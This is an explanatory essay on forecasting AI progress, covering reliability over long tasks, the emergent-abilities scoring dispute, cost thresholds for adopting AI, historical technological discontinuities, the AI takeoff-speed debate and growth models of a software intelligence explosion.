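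Longer tasks can also make each step harder. In Zhao's four experiments, two open reasoning models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as more words came in. Most models did the first step almost perfectly, but without written reasoning, even the best model tested was getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own.

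Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Under the formula, all of that gain would come from fewer errors per step, but part of it came from preventing one error from causing the next.

### Right once and right every time

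*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared single-try accuracy with consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The last column below shows what that chance would be if errors were independent.

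| Model | Single try | All 16 correct | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |

Small differences in single-try accuracy become large ones when a model must be right every time. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 by 8 points on a single try and by 24 when every try must be correct. But every model does far better on the stricter measure than it would if its errors were independent across tries, because they are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly on all four tries, barely below its single-try score. Nearly all its failures are on questions it always gets wrong.

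On average across the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall on the strict score comes from questions that a model always misses, and half from questions that it sometimes gets right. Trying again won't help with a kind of question the model always misses, but a company can avoid using the model for it once somebody has noticed the pattern. Occasional errors may go away on another try, but nobody knows beforehand which answers will be wrong.

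Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that had tripped up at least one model, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, less than the best models, and the researchers didn't test whether people would be right every time.

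### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers ran into the problem of all-or-nothing scores several years earlier, when they began comparing language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper gave dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) then did much better than chance.

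The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault, but Google's larger PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without a major change of design.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Exact-match scoring therefore makes steady improvement look like a sudden, late jump. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by how many corrections each would need, the jump disappeared. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models did slightly better than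 chance, which earlier tests had been too short to show.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, both of which give full marks or none. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image models simply by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

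Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains. They showed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the models were assigning higher probability to the right answers well before their scores rose. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the sudden gains, partly because these also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also imposes a threshold, since it depends only on which option the model ranks first. When they scored Google's LaMDA models using the probability the models gave each option, the jumps disappeared on multiple-choice tasks too.

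Some later findings are harder to attribute to scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) ranks models by pre-training loss (how badly they predict text) instead of by size. On some tasks, performance improved sharply only once the loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scores. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a clearer case, an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers. This shows that genuine steps can exist, but not that they are common in commercial models. It is also consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued only that some reported jumps were artefacts and were probably right about most of the BIG-Bench examples.

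A smoother score helps forecasters more than users, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong and a program with one serious bug may not run. Forecasters also need to know how the smooth score relates to the result people care about, and this is where forecasts are weakest. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established trends in pre-training loss with the much poorer record of predicting particular abilities. A model's overall quality can improve exactly as forecast even if forecasters fail to predict when it will first write a working program.

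### Thresholds of use

Employers make all-or-nothing decisions as well. Suppose a job costs $100 when a person does it. An AI attempt costs $5, checking the result costs $35, and a person redoes the job whenever the AI fails. If p is the AI's chance of success, the cost of using it is:

5 + 35 + 100 × (1 − p)

This is below $100 only if p is above 40%, so the employer gains nothing by using the AI at 39% but saves money by trying it on every job at 41%.

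Even an AI that never fails can be too expensive to use. If an attempt cost $70, the attempt and the check together would cost $105, more than the person costs. Cutting the price of an attempt to $50 would make the AI worth using at any success rate above 85%, even if its ability did not improve.

The AI has to pass a higher threshold before it can work unsupervised. If an uncaught mistake costs $3,600, the cost without checking is 5 + 3,600 × (1 − p), which is lower than the cost with checking once p exceeds 99%. Costs change smoothly as the AI crosses this threshold, but the demand for human work falls suddenly, because a person checks every job when p is 98.9% and none when it is 99.1%.

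That second threshold is hard to forecast because, as Ord notes, much useful work requires 99% reliability, but this is also where the estimates disagree most. A twentyfold difference in time horizon is more than four doublings. Two forecasters who agree on the 50% horizon and its growth could therefore still disagree about when an AI will be ready for the same job, by about 16 months at the recent pace or two and a half years at the older one.

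Employers across an economy need not switch to AI at the same time. They pay different wages and face different costs from mistakes, so their thresholds for switching differ, and total use can rise smoothly even if each employer switches overnight. Abrupt changes are most likely where many users do similar work, face similar costs and get access to the same new model at once.

### Did a trend predict it? Mathematics in 2026

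Between May and November 2026, AI solved a series of famous mathematical problems. The introduction to *Humanity's First Exam* mentions formally verified progress in September on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checkable proof in November of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

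Someone following AI's results in mathematics could reasonably have expected it to start solving open problems soon. Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks was already accelerating. In June, the best model answered six or seven of the ten research-level questions in the second round of a test called First Proof, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

They couldn't have predicted which problems AI would solve, or when. There is usually no partial credit for work on a famous conjecture, and nobody knows how hard it is until someone solves it. Persistence also helps in mathematics in a way that it doesn't in unsupervised work. An AI can make thousands of attempts at a proof and needs only one to succeed, as long as a person or program can recognise the correct one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one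 success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | 1% | 10% | 63% |

On a test that allows one try per problem, all three of these AIs would score close to zero. Companies can also raise the chance of success by paying for more attempts, without any gain in ability. Real attempts aren't independent, so repetition helps less than it does in the table, but the basic pattern holds. This pattern also helps explain how models that contribute to historic proofs can still miscount coffee mugs. A model can produce a proof if just one attempt in a thousand succeeds, but it may be too unreliable for a job that nobody checks even if it gets only one answer in a thousand wrong.

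The run of results could therefore reflect steady improvement, faster improvement or a real jump. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how many problems the AIs tried and failed to solve, and how the failure rate changed over the year.

### The June spike in software vulnerabilities

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 software vulnerabilities rated high or critical, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. In April, Anthropic had announced that an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, could find vulnerabilities by itself, and that partner organisations were already using it to find and fix flaws in their software.

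The earlier disclosure data showed no sign of such a month. But if the monthly record had been rising by 20% a year, a 3.5-fold increase would put June almost seven years ahead of the trend, which is below AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate jump.

A jump in disclosures doesn't imply an equal jump in the AI's ability. As with a proof, an AI needs only one successful attempt to find a vulnerability, and people can confirm the result afterwards. Old software also contains many years of accumulated flaws, so the first AI that can easily find a certain kind of flaw may uncover many at once. Organisations often wait until they have a fix before they disclose a flaw, so the June disclosures may include several months of discoveries.

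Trends in capability gave better warning than the disclosure counts, but they didn't show when the change would come. AI had been getting steadily better at programming and security tasks, so its use for finding flaws was no surprise. But by the time Mythos Preview appeared, METR's time horizons were nearing the limit of what its tests could measure. The disclosure counts of later months are a better test of what happened in June. They should fall back towards the old level if the AI mostly cleared a backlog, but stay high if it finds flaws in new code just as quickly.

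## When a new method breaks the trend

Some jumps remain even under a finer scoring rule. For about 80 years, passenger liners crossed the Atlantic a little faster with each new record. Then in 1919 the airmen Alcock and Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best regular liner. AI Impacts calculates that their flight was 351 years ahead of the earlier trend. The jump came from switching from ships to planes, which were improving faster.

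### How planes overtook ships

Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest liners averaged in 1909. If it could have flown the roughly 1,600 miles required, it would have beaten the ships to that speed by only about six years. Because it couldn't, 16 years of gains in plane speed showed up in the Atlantic speed record all at once.

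A delay in adopting a faster-improving method can turn steady progress into a jump. Suppose an old method improves by 3% a year and a new one by 30%. If people can use both for the same job, the new one overtakes the old one without a jump, and the record starts to rise faster. But if an obstacle keeps the new method out of use after it would have caught up, its performance relative to the old method grows by 26% a year. After one year of delay, it is almost eight years ahead of the old trend. After ten years, it is ten times better than the old method and 79 years ahead.

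The size of the jump also depends on how much money goes into each method. If several well-funded groups are working on the new method, one of them will probably put it to use while it is only slightly better than the old one. If hardly anyone has tried it, a single large project can produce something far better than what existed before. Christiano explains the jump made by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, by saying that too few people had cared about computer Go to make the smaller improvements that would have come first. Heavy investment in the old method also makes a jump smaller, because it raises the performance that the new method has to beat.

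In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped again, this time by about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to go far. Grace puts the minimum for the shortest Atlantic crossing at about 7,000 knots, so the first missile able to cross was certain to break the record by a huge margin. Only someone who tracked rockets as well as planes could have seen this coming. For AI, the equivalent is to watch methods that aren't yet good enough to hold any records.

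### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts gathered possible jumps from its own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which it offered a bounty. It found usable historical data for 38 trends in 21 areas. Sixty-three events pushed at least one trend ten or more years ahead of its earlier pace, but in most cases the earlier data were too noisy or covered too short a period for the jump to be clear. Ten events clearly pushed a trend more than a century ahead.

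| Date | Event | What jumped | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1850s | SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | Non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
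| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as its size. The 16 trends of that kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A determined builder can often set a record in one feature by giving up others. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air in the First World War, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and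 gradualism*, a summary of a 2021 debate between AI safety researchers, draws a parallel with AI, where setting a record on one benchmark is much easier than having a large effect on the economy.

Nuclear weapons broke the trend in a major feature of explosives, their power for a given weight. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy, and developing them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. They also depend on a threshold, because each round of splitting atoms sets off the next. The reaction dies out if each round is 0.1% smaller than the one before, but grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 rounds if each is 0.1% larger. There may have been no similar jump in cost-effectiveness, since AI Impacts found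 no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons were more cost-effective than ordinary explosives.

Superconductors show how a new method can start modestly. They carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and physicists thought theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, 26 years ahead of the trend. A year later a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin. After the discovery, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

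Jumps often come with a change in growth rate like this. Grace counted 15 trends in which the growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, we should expect fast progress to continue after a jump.

### What the past implies for AI

The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years of earlier progress. The jump that stands out came in 2007 and was worth just over five years, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in labelling images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although there were just two years of earlier results for comparison.

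AI Impacts (2019) found a large, clear jump in 32% of its trends, but that figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general. The group explained that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases and was deliberately looking for jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Working mostly from their Wikipedia entries, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the list) and guessed that a third of those, or 8% of the list, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

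A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had investigated seven of the technologies Sempere considered likely big jumps and had confirmed three. This is close to Sempere's guess of a third, but seven is a very small sample. Sempere then raised his estimate for AI to 30%, though he said he hadn't done so in a principled way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for a figure as low as 5%. People can therefore draw estimates that differ by a factor of six from the same history, depending on how unusual they think AI is.

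Measuring jumps in years of progress creates a bigger problem in a field that moves as fast as AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would take an AI from tasks that take a person five minutes to tasks that take a person six working years. Much smaller jumps could be dangerous, and the base rate of ten-year or hundred-year jumps is almost no help in estimating how likely those smaller jumps are. The history is more useful for identifying what causes jumps: a faster-improving method that some obstacle has kept out of use, or a sudden rise in spending.

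Spending alone would have to rise enormously to produce a ten-year jump in AI. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one commenter considered a secret $1 trillion project at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Computing budgets were growing so fast that the project would have been just under four years ahead of the trend. Ordinary budgets have grown since then, so a secret project now has even less room to get ahead through spending alone.

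### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky expects AI capabilities to jump whatever the base rate of such jumps, and his main evidence is the human species. Animals had been evolving for about 500 million years when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, roughly seven million years ago. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* scales this timeline to the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years equivalent to about one year. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a cleverer animal, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Companies might therefore enlarge their AI models many times with modest results before one further enlargement has overwhelming results.

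Christiano replies that evolution favoured whatever helped an individual ape leave more descendants, not science or technology. A simple change that would have made apes much better at building on each other's knowledge could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems and will try such a change as soon as they find it, so he expects useful abilities to appear early, in a weak form, and to improve steadily.

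Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, tested this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that animals could easily have evolved culture if evolution had selected for it, and a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

One of Ngo's reasons for doubt is that culture may be inherently abrupt. If an animal copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives for 1 ÷ (1 − p) copies on average, which is 10 copies at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Knowledge might hardly accumulate until copying becomes reliable, and then accumulate very quickly, even in a species being bred for culture. Ngo also thought AI researchers might spend years looking in the wrong direction while computing power built up, which would make the eventual discovery more powerful.

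Shah answered that the goal of the search matters more than its quality. A physics student who needs abstract algebra for relativity may learn it very quickly, so their skill in algebra would jump while their skill in physics would not. Similarly, human intelligence could jump because evolution was selecting for something else. But people select AI systems for intelligence, so even a clumsy search should produce steady gains.

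Progress since then fits Christiano's reply better. AI has spent years between useless and human-level, and companies have sold it at every stage. The time horizons METR measures for AI models grew from minutes to about a working week, and no single model accounted for most of the rise. A jump could still come later, but Yudkowsky's analogy gave no particular reason to expect such a long and useful middle stage.

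### The last gear

Yudkowsky also thinks general intelligence may depend on a missing ingredient. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes his description of "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, which nobody had done by enlarging earlier failed designs. Yudkowsky also points out that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions.

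Christiano answers that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build. If many people want the thing and the worse version is nearly as good, somebody will build the worse version first. Competition gives people a reason to look for every intermediate step. Yudkowsky doubts that market competition makes people search so thoroughly. He thinks valuable ideas can go unnoticed even in plain sight, and that the first group to find the right one could gain a decisive lead.

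Nuclear weapons became the test case for this dispute. Rob Bensinger, who sided with Yudkowsky, argued that the way to predict the first bomb's effect was to calculate it from the physics, and that the history of steam engines and telescopes was irrelevant. Shah agreed that physics gave good reason to expect a jump in that case, since the energy source was entirely new. But he saw nothing comparable in AI, and Yudkowsky hadn't identified a specific ingredient that existing neural networks lacked.

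Reasoning models are probably the closest AI has come so far to a new method that breaks the trend, but the initial jump equaled only a few months of earlier progress. The faster growth afterwards mattered more, as it did with superconductors.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement large enough to bet on, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the middle of the decade. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Yudkowsky's estimate as 16%, and Christiano thought it less likely. An AI reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* described the baseline as already high, though no AI had yet reached gold.

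OpenAI announced a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that month, from an experimental reasoning model working under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) includes the company's description of the progress leading to this result, measured by the time top human competitors need per problem: about 0.1 minutes on the easiest of the tests that AI had mastered, then one minute, then ten, and about 100 minutes at the Olympiad. Google announced its own gold-level result a few days later (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025).

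AI systems reached gold sooner than either Yudkowsky or Christiano had thought likely, which counts in favour of Yudkowsky's higher estimate. But a weaker system had reached silver a year earlier, and two competing companies reached gold at almost the same time, which supports Christiano.

### Trends that people see only afterwards

Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that smooth trends may not help with prediction. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, its score at predicting text on a standard benchmark mostly continued the earlier trend. But the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that nobody could have said beforehand at which score a model would go from an amusing toy to a useful tool. Yudkowsky expects that even a catastrophic takeoff would produce some curves that look smooth in hindsight.

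Christiano offered to forecast whatever Yudkowsky cared about, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does. He expected gradual change on those measures too, and was sceptical of predicting jumps in something nobody could measure. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would keep large advances from showing up in economic figures until it was too late.

Forecasters now have better measures than they did during that debate. Time horizons show what kind of work an AI can do, which text-prediction scores never did, and forecasters could see from their growth that AI able to work on week-long tasks was coming. Yudkowsky's point still applies to specific achievements, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026.

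Gwern also pointed out that each method tends to follow an S-shaped curve, so a long trend continues only if a new method arrives as the old one flattens out. Go programs based purely on searching through possible moves had stalled before AlphaGo, and in 2021 they still couldn't match human champions. A straight line over several decades may therefore contain many changes of method, which complicates the case for gradual progress. Anyone who extends the line assumes that the next method will arrive on time and be about as good as the last.

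### Other reasons to expect a jump

In early 2018, at about the time of Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds*, Grace's *Will AI see sudden progress?* announced a collection of arguments for a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. AI Impacts lists 11 arguments and found none convincing. One is the comparison with chimpanzees, and another is that AI might improve itself, which could make growth very fast but wouldn't strictly be a jump.

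One of its standard replies was that large jumps are extremely rare. At that point, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. The finished study found many more, and Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought. This weakens the reply, so the individual arguments are worth re-examining.

Two arguments for sudden leaps in AI are about the nature of intelligence. The first is that if small differences in brain size produce large differences in ability, extra hardware might do the same for AI. AI Impacts answered that if hardware helped that much, developers would already be using as much as they could, and companies have been adding it for years without a large jump. The second is that intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm. Reasoning models lend this some support, since a fairly simple change in training improved performance on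 many kinds of task. But the change mainly sped up progress, so it is better evidence for sudden changes of pace than for sudden leaps.

Copying might also cause a sudden jump. Once a company has trained one AGI, it can run a great many copies, because training takes far more computing power than running a single copy. AI Impacts replied that these would replace many copies of a slightly worse program. This still seems right, because each new model mostly takes over computers that were running the previous one. Reasoning models also use more computing power for each answer, so a company can run fewer of them at once. Copying wouldn't create a jump, but it could greatly magnify one with another cause.

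Some technologies are impressive in some respect from the start. The first plane, for example, was already 40 feet wide. AI Impacts doubted that this happens with anything important, because people have usually pursued the same goal by other means. AI's long record of partly useful systems supports that view. AI Impacts was more open to an argument from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered several board games. It said that one substantial jump in recent AI, on a measure people had worked hard to improve, would make it expect more. Progress in 2024 fell far short of its threshold for such a jump, which is ten years of progress at the earlier rate, made all at once.

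Thresholds of value are a more plausible cause. An AI might suddenly become worth far more once it could do a complete job, or once it was slightly better than the people it competed with. AI Impacts replied that developers spend more to reach a valuable threshold, which uses up much of the gain. If a gun were a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed, manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. People also differ greatly in skill, so AI doesn't overtake all of them at once. Both replies hold for the economy as a whole, but they are less reassuring about a dangerous ability, because a jump in performance matters there even if it was expensive.

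The argument that has strengthened most since 2018 is about uneven skills. To replace a person, an AI must be good enough at every part of the job. By the time its weakest skill is adequate, many of its others may be far better than a person's. AI Impacts replied that people can cover for the weak skills in the meantime, but admitted that this doesn't always work. For example, drivers can let a computer choose the route, but they can't use its faster reactions while they are steering.

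Today's models are extremely uneven. They have produced historic proofs, but they also miscount coffee mugs. As long as a person has to make up for a weak skill, the work can go only about as fast as that person. Once that skill is good enough, the AI's speed and other strengths can all come into use at once. Similarly, years of gains in aircraft speed affected the record for crossing the Atlantic only when planes had enough range to make the trip.

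## How AI's work on AI could make growth explosive

AI companies already use AI to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. If this work leads to better AI, which then does more of the work, progress could keep speeding up without any new method or sudden jump. Most recent studies of this feedback concern a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better software sustains the acceleration while the amount of hardware stays fixed. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can run better software on the computers it already owns.

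Growth accelerates only if the AI workforce expands faster than the amount of work that each improvement takes. That amount rises as researchers use up the easy improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that can be made only once. So an explosion may not follow once machines can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

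### A workforce that copies itself

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies of it. Growth after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

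| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if progress fizzles | Months | Papers needed if progress explodes | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, and the workforce also doubles each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential. If each doubling takes three times as many papers, the workforce falls behind and each doubling takes longer than the last. If it takes one and a half times as many, the workforce gets ahead and each doubling takes less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

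### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for innovation in general:

rate of increase in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on given hardware. R is research effort, and δ is a constant. λ is the return to extra effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, a research team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth keeps shrinking.

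Now suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and dividing both sides by A, gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

The constant k includes the amount of hardware. Researchers usually combine λ and β into a single ratio, the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β. As A rises, growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

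The equation implies that each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The next table shows three cases where β = 1, with time in multiples of the first doubling time.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 87% | 100% | 115% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.29 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
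| Time for infinitely many doublings | 7.7 | Infinite | Infinite |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times better. If the first doubling took six months, all ten would take just under three years at λ = 1.2, five years at λ = 1 and ten years at λ = 0.8. Growth that slows down can therefore still produce large improvements, especially if it starts fast.

Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. r can still be 1.2 if ideas get harder to find more slowly. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.75, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take about ten times as long as the first. r determines whether growth accelerates, but calculating how quickly it accelerates requires knowing λ and β separately.

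Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of effort. If software doubled every year while effort doubled every two years, r would be 2.

### Work that stays slow

So far AI has done everything. Suppose instead that a share f of the work stays at its old speed, while AI makes the rest s times faster:

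total speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

If a tenth of the work stays at its current speed, an AI that does the rest ten times faster makes research only 5.3 times faster overall. If it does the rest 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 9.2 times, and at 1,000 times faster it is 9.9. However fast the AI gets, the overall speed-up stays below ten times. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year, but it wouldn't sustain further acceleration.

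AI can raise this ceiling by taking over more of the work. If the slow share falls from a tenth to a twentieth, the ceiling rises from 10 to 20. The formula also assumes that researchers need every kind of work in fixed proportions. If they can make up for a shortage of one kind by doing more of another, the ceiling is much higher. In Tadepalli's model of research, where tasks partly substitute for one another, leaving a tenth of the tasks to people gives a ceiling of about 370.

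### Labour and experiments

Researchers need computing power as well as ideas, because they have to test the ideas. With hardware fixed, a growing AI workforce would have to share the same computers for its experiments. The Cobb–Douglas form, a standard formula in economics, treats labour and experiments as partial substitutes:

R = E^γ × L^(1 − γ)

E is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on experiments, between 0 and 1. If γ is a half, 100 times as much labour produces only ten times as much research effort. Growth can still accelerate, but r must now exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 if γ is a half. In this form, γ also equals the share of research spending that goes on computing power. Tadepalli cites an estimate of about two-thirds for that share, which would raise the threshold to 3.

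Labour and experiments may be easier or harder to substitute for each other than the Cobb–Douglas form implies. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other, and equals 1 in that form. The table below shows total research effort, starting from 1, as labour increases and experiment compute stays fixed, with the two weighted equally.

| σ | How well labour replaces experiments | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
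|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Easily | 30 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | Partly | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | Poorly | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | Not at all | 1 | 1 |

If σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

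To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace labour with computing power will buy much more computing power as its relative price falls. When they treated all research compute alike, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow explosive growth. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10. σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

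The data are too thin to choose between these answers. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a figure that comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

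Much of the disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Better software reduces the computing power that any given experiment needs. Small experiments can also be informative, and Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AIs doing the research could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. But better software also makes the largest models more powerful, so an experiment close to their scale uses as much of the hardware as before. Testing ideas at a thousandth of full scale allows 1,000 times as many experiments, but that gain comes only once. For the number of useful experiments to keep growing, AI would have to draw conclusions from experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of full scale.

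### Davidson's 2023 model

In January 2023, Davidson combined these forces in the compute-centred model that put takeoff at about three years. In its feedback loops, impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI helps design better chips and software. The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others. Davidson gave each a range of values and ran many simulations with values drawn from those ranges.

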